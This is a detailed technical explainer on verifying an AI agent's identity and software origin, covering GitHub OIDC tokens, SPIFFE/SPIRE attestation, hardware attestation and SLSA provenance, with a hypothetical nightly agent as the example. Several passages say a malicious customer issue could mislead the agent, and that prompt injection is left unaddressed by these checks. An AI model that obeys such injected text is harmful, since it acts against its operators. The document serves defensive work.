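Hyphens are also legal in GitHub names, so the new string could describe either octocat, with the ID 123456, or a different account named octocat-123456 that still used the old format. A cloud service that compared only the text could not tell them apart. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* recounts how one of the company's researchers noticed this within hours and confirmed it with test accounts. This collision could have affected active organisations, whereas recycling affects only names that their owners have given up.

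The researcher reported the flaw the next day, and GitHub disabled the feature about an hour later. The feature had been available for roughly a day, and only to owners who opted in. BoostSecurity found no evidence that anyone was compromised.

GitHub then reissued the format with @ as the separator, which no GitHub name can contain:

`repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`

Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 use this format by default. Other repositories keep the names-only subject unless they opt in. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that organisations run on their own machines, doesn't offer the new format.

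If the reports repository dates from 2024 and example-org has changed nothing, its tokens still contain only names. The new default still gives it some protection, because someone who takes over an abandoned name and creates a repository under it today gets a subject with IDs, which doesn't match an old rule. Skverer therefore sees no need to repair old rules for GitHub. But a repository re-created under a recycled name before the change could still use the old format, so it still makes sense to delete rules that no workload needs.

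Opting in to the new subject format can stop a working agent. The UK Ministry of Justice's *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims* warns its administrators that a credential for the old subject won't match tokens in the new format. Microsoft recommends keeping credentials for both subjects during the switch. The administrator creates a credential for the new subject, switches the repository to the new format, checks that the workflow can obtain a token, and then removes the old credential.

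Renaming a repository has the same effect and is easier to overlook. If example-org renames reports to customer-reports, the subject changes in both name and format, so an exact rule no longer matches and the agent gets no credentials that night. Even a rule already written for the new format fails after a rename, because the subject still includes the name next to the ID.

### Matching on permanent IDs

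The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software, avoided both the recycling problem and the hyphen problem. It lets a GitHub workflow exchange an identity token for permission to upload a package. When a project's maintainer enters the repository owner's name, PyPI looks up the owner's numeric ID and stores it, according to its *Internals and Technical Details*. At every exchange, PyPI compares the stored ID with the token's `repository_owner_id`. If somebody else has taken over the name, the IDs differ and the exchange fails.

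The hyphen was harmless for the same reason. PyPI gets the owner's ID in a separate claim, so it doesn't have to work out where a name ends and a number begins. PyPI still compares names for GitLab projects, and according to its security page, a re-created group could pass the check.

In guidance for the Open Source Security Foundation, Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, recommends PyPI's approach to other package registries. A registry should accept names, which people find easier to enter, then look up the IDs and save those. This doesn't work for a workflow's file name, which has no permanent ID. Larson also advises registries not to rely on the issuer, subject and audience alone.

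An administrator can apply the same idea to the nightly agent. At Anthropic, the rule can place conditions on individual claims alongside the subject and audience:

- `repository_owner_id` and `repository_id` hold the numbers for example-org and reports.
- `workflow_ref` holds the full path of nightly-agent.yml on main.
- `event_name` is `schedule`.
- `runner_environment` is `github-hosted`, if the team never uses its own machines for this job.

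This rule would still refuse the agent after a rename, because `workflow_ref` includes the repository's name. The team would lose a night's report and have to update the rule, but that is a much smaller problem than admitting a stranger. On AWS, the administrator can test the two IDs directly but must configure GitHub to include the workflow file and the event in `sub`.

### How often rules are too broad

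Recycled names are a problem even for carefully written rules. Other rules have admitted unrelated workflows from the start because they didn't check the subject at all. For *No keys attached* (2023), researchers at Datadog, a monitoring and security company, collected the identifiers of more than 500 AWS roles in over 275 accounts from public workflow files. They then tried to obtain credentials for each role with a token from an unrelated repository of their own.

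Datadog reports that "a number" of the roles accepted it, without saying how many, so the study shows that the mistake occurred in practice but gives no rate. The 500 roles Datadog tested all came from teams that had published the identifiers, and those teams may not be typical.

One of the open roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service, and its configuration looked correct. The team had written it in Terraform, a tool that creates cloud settings from text files, with one condition on the subject and another on the audience, each under its own `StringEquals` heading. When a heading appears twice in the same block, Terraform keeps only the last one, so it discarded the subject condition without an error. Datadog could read private code through this role and could have changed the stored copies. The Government Digital Service corrected the rule within 26 hours of the report and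 found no sign of exploitation in its logs. A reviewer who read the finished rule in AWS instead of the Terraform file would have seen that the condition was missing.

Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create a role for GitHub's issuer unless the role's rule restricts `sub` with more than a bare wildcard. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS doesn't re-examine existing roles until somebody edits their rules, so a role created without this restriction in 2023 may still be open. The check also accepts `repo:example-org/*`, because that pattern includes an organisation name.

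GitHub Enterprise customers can also use an issuer address unique to their enterprise. AWS then rejects tokens from workflows outside the enterprise, even if the rule has no subject condition. This does not protect against other workflows within the enterprise.

There is little evidence about rules that name the right organisation but admit too many of its workflows. BoostSecurity calls whole-repository wildcards extremely common and whole-organisation wildcards even more so, but gives no figures. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of its customers, reports that 54% of organisations that use GitHub Actions with AWS have stopped using stored keys there, up from 45% a year earlier. The figure is 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. Datadog took these numbers from login records, which show that a workflow used a rule but not which other workflows the same rule would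 have admitted.

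## Identifying agents that run outside a hosted build service

A pipeline can also deploy an agent to the organisation's own machines instead of running it in a GitHub job. Suppose nightly-agent.yml starts the agent on example-org's cluster, a group of machines managed by the Kubernetes software, and then finishes. GitHub's identity token describes the job that deployed the agent, and it expires after about five minutes. The agent may still be running hours later, so it needs its own identity. The cluster has to supply this identity because GitHub can't observe what runs on example-org's machines.

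SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for such identities. SPIRE is its reference implementation.

### How SPIRE identifies a running process

An organisation that uses SPIFFE sets up a trust domain, within which one authority signs every identity. Each workload has a SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://example.org/nightly-agent`, where example.org is the trust domain. The SPIRE Server acts as the authority, and a SPIRE Agent runs on every machine (node) in the cluster. A SPIRE Agent is a background program with no language model in it.

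SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a process gets its identity:

1. **Node attestation.** When a SPIRE Agent starts, it proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS it sends an identity document that AWS supplies to each virtual machine, and the server asks AWS whether the document is valid. On Kubernetes it can send a token from the cluster instead.
2. **Registration entries.** The server gives the SPIRE Agent a certificate of its own and sends it the entries that apply to that node. An entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, the properties a process must have to receive that ID.
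3. **Request.** The AI agent asks the SPIRE Agent for its identity over a local socket, which connects programs on the same machine. It doesn't need a password or key for this.
4. **Workload attestation.** The SPIRE Agent gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel and uses it to look up other properties. The kernel supplies the user ID. The kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes controls the node, supplies details such as the service account.
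5. **Issue.** The SPIRE Agent compares these properties with its entries and returns the identity document for the entry that matches.

The document is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) and has two main forms. One is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use. It comes with a private key, so two services can check each other's identity when they connect without either sending a secret. The other is a JWT, like GitHub's identity token, and anyone who holds it can use it.

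The nightly agent would use the JWT to get its cloud credentials. Avirneni gives an example in which an AWS role trusts the SPIRE Server's web address as an identity issuer and requires a particular SPIFFE ID in the subject. SPIRE replaces GitHub as the issuer, and the rest of the exchange stays the same. The example needs correcting because its sample token has `spiffe://org.example` as the issuer, but the role trusts `spire.example.org`, so AWS would refuse the token.

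Avirneni's sample JWT lasts an hour, so it can give the agent a longer-lived access token than a GitHub token can. Anthropic grants at most 600 seconds of access for a GitHub token, but grants the federation rule's full default of 3,600 seconds for a new one-hour JWT. An administrator who wants to keep the shorter lifetime has to set it in the federation rule or in SPIRE.

The AI agent can request new SVIDs for as long as it runs, and GitHub's six-hour limit on jobs doesn't apply in the cluster, so the team should set its own time limit on the agent. Deleting the registration entry also stops new SVIDs, usually within seconds, because SPIRE Agents contact the server every five seconds by default. Any SVID the AI agent already holds still works until it expires.

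Short certificate lifetimes trade off against reliability. By default, SPIRE replaces a certificate halfway through its life, so a one-hour certificate has only about 30 minutes left if the server fails just before the replacement. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that guarantees more time to recover, with a minimum of 24 hours. The certificate must last at least 12 hours longer than the guaranteed time, so a team that wants to survive a day-long outage needs certificates that last at least 36 hours.

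### A registration entry for the nightly agent

Example-org needs two entries, because a single entry can't combine node selectors with workload selectors. The first covers the machines. Following the pattern in SPIFFE's *Quickstart for Kubernetes*, it gives the ID `spiffe://example.org/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent` to every SPIRE Agent in example-org's cluster that runs under the expected Kubernetes account. The entry for the nightly agent then refers to that ID as its parent:

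| Field | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://example.org/nightly-agent` | None; this is the identity the process receives |
| Parent ID | `spiffe://example.org/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent` | The process runs on a node of this cluster |
| Selector | `k8s:ns:reports` | It runs in the namespace reports, a named partition of the cluster |
| Selector | `k8s:sa:nightly-agent` | It runs under the Kubernetes service account nightly-agent |
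| Selector | `k8s:container-image:` followed by the image's name and digest | Its container comes from exactly this image |
| Selector | `unix:uid:1000` | It runs as user 1000 |

A process must meet all of these conditions. The container image is the package of files that holds the agent program and its libraries, and the digest is a hash of the image's contents. An entry could instead use the image's tag, which is a label. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation of a commercial SPIFFE product, warns that somebody can upload another image under the same tag, and recommends a digest wherever a policy needs a fixed image.

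The digest makes the entry harder to maintain, because each new version of the agent has a new digest and gets no identity until someone updates the entry. A team will probably want the pipeline to do this, but a pipeline that can edit entries can assign any identity in the trust domain to any process. Tekton, a pipeline system for Kubernetes, is designed this way. Its instructions register Tekton's controller as an administrator of the SPIRE Server, although they also mark the SPIRE support as "not yet functional".

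The quickstart's workload entry is fine for a tutorial, but copying it into production would be a mistake. Its only selectors are the namespace `default` and the service account `default`. Kubernetes assigns that account to any pod (a container or group of containers that it starts together) whose author didn't choose one. Every such pod in the default namespace would get the same identity, so the entry is too broad in the same way as a federation rule that admits a whole organisation.

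### What the identity shows about the agent and its pipeline

When the storage service receives a JWT with the nightly agent's SPIFFE ID, its operators can conclude that a process with the right image, account and user ID requested the JWT, provided they trust example-org's SPIRE Server and know what the entry requires. This is better evidence about the code than GitHub's `workflow_sha`, which doesn't cover the agent program.

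Even so, the digest covers only what is in the image. It stays the same if someone starts the image with a different command, environment variables or system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). It also doesn't cover packages the agent downloads after it starts. The nightly agent's model runs on the provider's machines, so nothing in example-org's cluster can show which version of the model answered.

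The SVID has no claim for the pipeline's repository, branch, workflow or event, so it doesn't show whether nightly-agent.yml deployed the agent. If tests.yml or an administrator working from a laptop creates a pod in the reports namespace with the same account and image, that pod gets the same identity.

The administrator can restore the connection by allowing only nightly-agent.yml to deploy to that namespace, using a rule on `workflow_ref`. The storage service still can't check this restriction, because it exists only in the cluster's settings. Avirneni proposes giving the deploying job and the deployed program separate SPIFFE IDs and having them authenticate each other at the handover, which would let a team trace a deployment to its job. His paper describes the design but doesn't report a test. Some products can also require the image to be signed before they issue an identity, as Teleport's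 *Sigstore Workload Attestation* explains.

### Processes that SPIRE cannot tell apart

SPIRE identifies a process only by its selectors, so two processes with the same selectors get the same identity. This matters for AI agents because they often run other programs as tools. If the nightly agent starts a shell command in its own container as user 1000, that command can request the agent's SVID. The user ID selector prevents this only if the team runs tools under a different user.

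Copies of an agent also share a SPIFFE ID. If example-org runs five copies to get through a backlog of issues and a malicious issue misleads one of them, the ID doesn't distinguish that copy from the other four. SPIRE's optional rate limit also treats callers with identical selectors as one caller.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) deliberately deploys copies of one container image under names such as summarizer-hr and summarizer-tech, and a separate policy gives each name its own permissions. An administrator who wants SPIRE to distinguish such agents can give each one its own service account and registration entry.

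Another exception is the `authorized_delegates` setting, which lists programs that can obtain SVIDs for other workloads. If a delegate supplies a workload's selectors itself, the SPIRE Agent returns every matching identity without further checks. SPIFFE states that a delegate can impersonate those workloads. This list matters when judging an installation, because a process on it could obtain the nightly agent's SVID without meeting any of the conditions in the entry. SPIFFE is developing an alternative in which the SPIRE Agent always determines the selectors itself, but it is still experimental.

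### Evidence about the machine

The SPIRE Agent gets its information from the kernel and kubelet of the machine it runs on. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) calls this kind of attestation local by construction. An intruder who controls a node's kernel can therefore make any process look like the nightly agent. Node attestation with an AWS identity document wouldn't reveal this, because the document shows which virtual machine sent it but not whether someone has altered the software.

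The parent ID in the example makes the problem larger because, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, any node in the parent group can obtain SVIDs for the workload. An intruder on one such node could therefore get the nightly agent's identity even if the agent had never run there. Example-org could reserve a few nodes for the agent and define a narrower parent group for them.

To find out whether a machine's software is intact, another system has to examine evidence from it. The IETF has standard terms for this, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define by role:

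| Role | What it does | In the nightly agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state | The machine that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with a policy and produces an attestation result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The service that holds the agent's key or issues its credential |

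The verifier also needs a reason to believe the evidence. Usually the hardware's manufacturer provides one by certifying the key that signs it.

The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it wherever it needs access. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model suits an agent that uses several services, because the agent can reuse one result, but the result becomes less current with time. With a background check, each relying party can ask for fresh evidence, although it may see details of the machine that example-org would prefer to keep private. Either way, if the verifier is unavailable at night and the machine has no usable result saved, the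 agent can't start work.

The evidence normally builds up in layers, with each layer measuring the next, typically by hashing its software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer whose permanent start-up code measures the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, which could measure an application in the same way. A measurement is reliable only if the layer that made it is intact. No earlier layer measures the lowest one, so the verifier has to trust it without evidence.

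### Releasing a key only to measured software

Hardware-backed attestation puts that lowest layer in the processor. Some Intel and AMD server processors can run a program or a whole virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The processor measures the software loaded into this environment and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.

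A key service can then make access depend on the result. For example, it might hold the key that decrypts example-org's customer issues. When the agent's environment requests the key, a verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If both checks pass, the service releases the key. If someone has changed the agent's image, the measurement differs and the agent can't decrypt the issues. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same procedure for a manufacturer that wants to run a machine-learning model on customers' devices without revealing the model to the customers.

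Google Cloud's Confidential Space, for example, runs a container in a virtual machine with encrypted memory. Google's attestation service acts as the verifier and issues an OIDC token whose claims include the digest of the container image. An administrator can write a federation rule that requires this digest, so that Google grants access to a decryption key or a storage bucket only to a container from that image. The rule looks much like one for GitHub, but the claims come from a check of the running machine instead of a description of a pipeline job.

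In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, a proposed design for controlling agents, Sharma (2026) puts the extra cost of such machines at 10 to 20% and the time for one remote attestation at 200 milliseconds or more. That delay is negligible for an agent that attests itself once a night, but it might matter for one that does so before every action.

### What a measurement cannot show

A measurement taken at start-up describes the software before the agent has read anything. If the nightly agent receives its storage credential at 2:00 and reads a malicious issue at 2:05, the earlier measurement is still correct. A new measurement would also match, because the issue changes what the agent does without changing its program. Hardware attestation protects the agent from a dishonest machine operator or an altered image, but not from prompt injection.

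The hardware can also have flaws. Sharma notes that one disclosed in 2026, StackWarp, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and can break the integrity of a protected virtual machine. The fix includes new firmware, so a verifier should check the firmware version as well as the agent's measurement.

In 2025 researchers also defeated attestation on Intel and AMD processors by physically tampering with a server. Both manufacturers replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

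In practice, example-org's main concern is where the machine is located. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device on an organisation's own premises may deserve more trust than the same device held by someone else, and that a verifier can accept evidence from particular devices instead of from every device the manufacturer has made. A relying party that accepts any genuine processor would also accept one that an attacker has bought and tampered with. If it accepts only machines in a known cloud provider's data centres, an attacker needs physical access to those buildings to tamper with one, and example-org relies on the provider to prevent that.

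### How far agent platforms have adopted these methods

Most organisations haven't yet given their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The first figure doesn't measure SPIFFE use, since an agent can have its own account without attestation.

SPIFFE is ready for use. Otsuka and colleagues rate it and related IETF work on workload identity as the most mature option for authenticating agents, and they name the payments company Block as one of the first to run these standards in production. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, has accepted SPIFFE identities since version 1.21, so an agent with an SVID can retrieve a secret without needing a password for Vault first.

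Support in agent platforms is less advanced. Red Hat's demonstration uses one-hour certificates and Kagenti, an open-source agent manager, and Red Hat says it isn't part of a supported product. In the demonstration, SPIRE identifies the long-running services that handle requests, while individual agents appear only as names in a separate token. Kagenti can give an agent its own SPIFFE identity where the deployment allows it. AIMS, a draft standard for agent authentication, also builds on SPIFFE, but its security section still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

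Some of the hesitation comes from SPIFFE's dependence on infrastructure. In the OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) argues that SPIFFE works where one organisation controls the machines but doesn't extend naturally to agents that deal with other companies. This is only partly a problem for the nightly agent, because a cloud or model provider can check the signature on its JWT without seeing the cluster, just as it can with a GitHub token. But the provider has to register example-org's SPIRE Server in advance and take example-org's word for the node checks and selectors behind the identity. That is reasonable when the access concerns example-org's own data and bill, but it is a weaker basis for another company to let the agent into its systems.

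South also wants an agent's identity to include its model, version and capabilities, so that services can set access based on risk. A SPIFFE ID has no standard fields for these. Adding these details would help an administrator restrict an outdated agent, but the service would still need a way to verify them.

Work to combine SPIFFE with hardware evidence is at an early stage. Segat describes an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities on a node only while the node passes remote integrity checks by Keylime, an open-source program. This would address the compromised kernel directly. Two proposals to the IETF would carry hardware evidence in a workload's identity token or link it to an SVID, but as of Segat's September 2026 paper no working group had adopted either.

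Sharma goes further and proposes binding an agent's access token to the measurement of its trusted execution environment, so that a compromised host couldn't use a copy of the token. Nobody has tested this on hardware. Sharma checked a model of the design with software that explores every possible state, and found no violations in 324 distinct states. The model has variables for policies, actions and network failures, but none for the measurement or the token, so the result is no evidence that the binding works. The design also assumes that the processor itself is sound.

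## Checking how the agent's software was built

An identity token identifies the workflow that is running now. It doesn't show where the agent program came from, because a different workflow may have built it weeks earlier. Provenance is a signed record of which builder made the software, from which source and by which workflow.

Suppose a workflow called build-agent.yml, also on the main branch of example-org/reports, packages the agent as a container image whenever its code changes, and nightly-agent.yml starts the latest image every night. Because one pipeline builds the agent and another starts it, a service needs to check both the identity token and the provenance. If it checked only the token, it would accept the nightly run even if somebody had swapped the image. Checking the provenance would catch the swap, but a service that relied on provenance alone would accept a genuine image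 no matter who started it.

### The statement about a build

Build provenance usually comes as a statement in the in-toto format, an open format for signed claims about software. The statement's subject lists the files it covers, each with a cryptographic digest. Its predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and its predicate contains the claim. An envelope around the statement contains the signature.

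For build provenance, the predicate follows a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users. The provenance for the nightly agent's image would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The image's name and digest |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted runners |
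| Build type | A GitHub Actions workflow, which determines how to read the parameters |
| External parameters | The repository example-org/reports, the branch main and the path of build-agent.yml |
| Resolved dependencies | The source commit, and possibly the packages the build downloaded |

Because the subject contains a digest, changing one byte of the image produces a file that the statement doesn't cover.

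### Signing without a permanent key

A permanent signing key in the pipeline would bring back the stored secret that federation removed. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a job trade its identity token for a certificate instead, much as a cloud lets it trade the token for access. Teleport calls this keyless mode, although a key does exist for a moment:

1. The job creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one, with its identity token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
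2. Fulcio checks the token and returns a single-use certificate that links the public key to the workflow.
3. The job signs the provenance with the private key and throws that key away.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time.

The certificate expires soon after the build, but a cluster may check the image months later. The time in the log shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid. Example-org can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

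For private repositories, GitHub issues Enterprise customers certificates from its own copy of Fulcio and uses a timestamp service instead of the public log. A verifier that is set up to trust only the public Sigstore service will reject these signatures until the administrator adds GitHub's certificates to the verifier's trust roots.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a comparison of five package registries, explains that the certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. A verifier can therefore check these details much as a federation rule checks claims. The certificate also inherits a weakness of the identity token, because any code that can obtain the build job's token can get a certificate in that workflow's name. The value of the signature therefore depends on what the build steps can access.

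### What SLSA levels 2 and 3 require

SLSA grades build systems partly by how well they keep the build steps away from the provenance. At level 1 the provenance only has to exist. It may be unsigned, and SLSA's *Build* calls it trivial to forge. Levels 2 and 3 add these requirements, in which the control plane is the part of the platform that sets up and supervises builds:

| Subject | Build level 2 | Build level 3 |
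|---|---|---|
| Place of the build | A hosted platform, not somebody's workstation | The same, with a fresh environment for each build |
| Origin of the provenance | The control plane generates it, but the build may supply the output's name and digest and any optional field | The control plane generates or verifies every field, with the same exceptions |
| Signature | Users must be able to confirm that the provenance is authentic | The signing key also sits in a secure store that only the build service can reach, never the build steps |
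| Resistance to forgery | Some control must exist, with no minimum strength | Strong resistance to forgery by the platform's customers |
| External parameters | Some may be missing | The provenance lists all of them |
| Influence from other builds | No requirement | None from earlier or simultaneous builds, including through a shared cache |
| Remote access | No requirement | The platform opens no service for outside influence unless the provenance records its use |

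The exception for the output's digest gives an attacker little advantage, because someone who controls the build steps enough to report a false digest could instead produce a malicious file and report its digest correctly.

Level 3 protects a well-meant build from outside interference. A project can still build carelessly, and the build may download packages from the internet or hand work to a machine outside the platform's protection. SLSA also doesn't cover attacks by malicious insiders at the build platform. Verifiers can't read the level from the provenance, so each keeps its own list of builders and the highest level it trusts each one to meet. The specification's sample list includes a builder that claims level 3 but gets credit only for level 2.

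The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in practice in May 2026, when attackers published malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, according to SLSA's analysis of the attack. To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared reusable workflow instead of writing their own build.

If example-org does this, its verification rule has to change. When a project calls a reusable workflow from another repository, the certificate lists that repository as the signer and records the source repository in a separate field. A rule that requires build-agent.yml as the signer would reject the better-protected image. The new rule should require the shared workflow as the signer and example-org/reports as the source. Anyone who can edit the shared workflow then becomes a trust root for every image it builds.

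### Evidence about the source code

Build provenance leads back to a commit, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed that commit. SLSA 1.2 added a source track for this, with four levels that SLSA's *Source* defines:

- **Level 1:** The project keeps its code in a version control system.
- **Level 2:** Nobody can rewrite the history of a protected branch, and the code-hosting system issues signed source provenance for each new revision.
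- **Level 3:** The hosting system continuously enforces the organisation's own controls, such as required tests, and records that it did.
- **Level 4:** Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

These levels depend on continuous enforcement. If an administrator at example-org switches off required tests for an afternoon, the claim of continuous testing must restart from a later revision. A level also doesn't cover revisions made before the organisation adopted it.

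The hosting system publishes the result as a signed summary, so a cluster can check one statement instead of the whole history. The summary format in version 1.2 lists values for levels 0 to 3 but none for level 4, so it isn't quite finished. SLSA also lets each hosting system choose the format of its detailed source provenance, so rules based on that provenance are hard to move from one host to another.

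At SLSA level 4, an organisation may let a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, merge changes without the usual two-person review. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. An AI coding agent could meet that requirement as worded and still write harmful code because of prompt injection. A level 4 branch with an exception for such an agent therefore gives much less assurance than the level suggests.

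### Checking the nightly agent's image

Suppose nightly-agent.yml asks example-org's Kubernetes cluster to start the agent. A verifier in the cluster can check the image in this order:

1. **Image digest.** The verifier finds the digest of the requested image and fetches the statements stored for it. The digest in the provenance must match. The cluster then has to run the image by its digest, not its tag.
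2. **Signature.** The signature must be valid, and the certificate must come from a Fulcio service the verifier trusts. A log entry or timestamp must show that the job signed in time. The predicate type must be build provenance, or a signed list of the image's ingredients could pass instead.
3. **Expected builder.** The builder must be on the verifier's list at the required level. SLSA treats an unrecognised builder as level 1, so a rule that requires level 2 rejects it.
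4. **Repository and branch.** The source must be example-org/reports, the branch main and the workflow build-agent.yml. SLSA recommends rejecting any external parameter the verifier doesn't recognise, because an attacker might use it to change the result.
5. **Decision.** If everything matches, the cluster starts the image, and the identity service can give the agent its identity.

External parameters are easy to check when they contain little more than the repository. If they include a list of build commands that changes with every build, nobody can write a useful rule for them. SLSA recommends moving the commands into a file in the repository, where people review them like any other change.

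Some changes to the agent fail these checks and others don't:

| What happened | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the image after the build | Image digest |
| An employee built the image on a laptop | Signature |
| A workflow in an outsider's fork built it | Repository |
| build-agent.yml ran on an unreviewed branch | Branch |
| tests.yml built an image on main | Workflow file, if the rule names one |
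| The build downloaded a malicious package | None |
| Somebody started last year's image, which has a known flaw | None, unless the rule sets a minimum date |
| A customer's issue misled the running agent | None |

A provenance check keeps accepting an image built last year because its provenance is still genuine. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* supports rules that reject images whose log entries are too old, which helps as long as the team rebuilds regularly.

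### Systems that block the deployment

In Kubernetes, an admission controller reviews each request to start a container and can refuse it. GitHub documents how to set one up with Sigstore's Policy Controller, which blocks deployment of images that lack provenance from the customer's GitHub organisation. The standard policy accepts images from anywhere in the organisation, so example-org would need a narrower policy to accept only images built by build-agent.yml.

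Even after the controller and the policy are installed, the controller enforces the policy only in namespaces that the administrator has labeled for it.

Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* explains that an image must satisfy every policy that matches it, but needs approval from only one of the authorities listed in each policy. Adding another matching policy therefore makes the check stricter, while adding another authority to an existing policy makes it looser.

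Other tools work at the same point. Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, can require SLSA provenance that GitHub signed. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview for OPA Gatekeeper, another common policy engine. Block describes its own control, BinauthZ, which enforces SLSA's properties and helps the company comply with rules for financial reporting and card payments.

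Google Cloud's Binary Authorization can require images to come from a particular build system or pipeline. A related check, still in preview, examines the provenance of containers in clusters where an administrator has enabled continuous validation. The check wouldn't help with the nightly agent because it accepts only images built by Google's Cloud Build, according to Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check*.

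### Systems that withhold the identity

A service can also apply the check when a running program requests its identity, as Teleport does. Teleport's agent on the node finds the digest of the caller's image, fetches the signatures for that digest and sends them to Teleport's server. The server issues a SPIFFE identity only if the signatures satisfy the named policy. Teleport's sample policy accepts any workflow that ran on main in any of the organisation's repositories, so example-org would have to name build-agent.yml in its policy to exclude tests.yml.

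SPIRL also makes provenance a condition of identity, but if verification fails, it still identifies the process and leaves out the details about the signature. It is designed this way so that an outage of the public log doesn't cut off every workload. A rule must therefore require those details to be present, because one that only rejects a wrong signer would let an unsigned image through.

pkg.go.dev's *sigstore* (2024) documents a similar check in SPIRE 1.11.0. The check verified an image's signatures and attestations and turned the result into selectors, so a registration entry could require a particular signer. The latest release doesn't contain the package under that name, so an administrator should consult the current documentation before relying on the check.

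If the nightly agent's registration entry requires build-agent.yml as the signer instead of listing the image's digest, new images with that signer qualify automatically, and no pipeline needs permission to edit identities.

Google's Confidential Space applies a related condition when it issues a credential. The owner of a resource can list the fingerprint of a signing key instead of an image digest. This saves the same work, but the signature shows only that the key's owner approved the image, not how it was built.

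Google's internal system combines both conditions. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the controller of Borg, the company's cluster manager, also issues the certificates that jobs use to identify themselves. The controller checks each job against the policy for its service before granting a certificate. A job that fails this check does not start or receive a certificate, even if the employee who submitted it had permission to deploy.

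By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the image to its source and that the code came from the official repository. At least once a day, a separate process compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. In an emergency, an employee can override the check by giving a reason, and the system alerts Google's security team.

If example-org checks only deployments and somebody removes the label from the reports namespace, an unchecked image can start there. It will also get the agent's credentials if the identity rule tests only the namespace and account. If example-org checks only identities, the unchecked image gets no credentials, but it still runs and can use anything it can reach over the network.

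Neither kind of system applies when the agent runs inside a GitHub job. The workflow can verify the image in an early step and stop if the check fails. But GitHub's token service gives the job an identity token whether or not the workflow includes that step, and the token has no claim about the image. The model provider therefore depends on the workflow file to do the check, which is another reason for a federation rule to name that file.

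SLSA argues against relying on arrangements like this when a signed statement could be used instead. In theory an organisation can configure its systems so that only official software reaches production, but SLSA calls such configurations "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

### What build provenance omits for an agent

Much of what shapes an agent's behaviour may not be in the image at all:

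| Part of the agent | How it may reach the run | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A name in the settings; the model runs at the provider | At most the name, and only if it is in the image |
| System prompt | In the image, or passed in at the start | Only a prompt in the image |
| Tool definitions | In the image, or fetched from a tool server | Only definitions in the image |
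| Instruction files | Read from the repository during the run | Nothing in the image's provenance; the nightly run's commit may identify them |
| Customers' issues | Read during the run | Nothing |

A model's name is weak evidence even when the provenance covers it, because a provider can point the same name at a newer version. A tool definition from a remote server can also change from one night to the next, or within a single night.

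Instruction files, which hold a project's standing directions for agents, are easier to trace. If the nightly job checks out the commit recorded in its identity token, that commit determines what the files contain, and source provenance can show whether someone reviewed the commit.

The simplest way to cover prompts and tool definitions with build provenance is to put them into the image. Every change then needs a new build, which is slower but leaves a record. On Borg, Google instead applies its default policy to configuration as well as code, so employees can't change a job's command-line values or parameters without the review that code gets. A prompt passed as a parameter would fall under the same rule.

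Teams can already sign these materials separately, because an in-toto statement can carry other kinds of claims. The preview for Gatekeeper, for example, can require custom attestations as well as build provenance. But teams have not agreed on what such a statement should contain. SLSA 1.2 has a build track and a source track, but none for training a model or configuring an agent. If two companies each sign a system prompt, one signature may mean that a reviewer approved the prompt and the other only that a pipeline copied it.

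Signing is more developed for model files. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A team that downloads a signed model can confirm that nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them. The signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model, and it can't help the nightly agent, which never receives the files.

Even Google makes an exception to its controls for iterative development of machine-learning code, where review before each deployment doesn't suit the work. It uses other safeguards instead.

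### How much software has provenance

Provenance for the agent's image doesn't cover the packages inside it. SLSA levels apply to each item separately, so an image can meet build level 3 even if none of its libraries has provenance. A careful verifier would check the packages too, but most of them don't have provenance to check.

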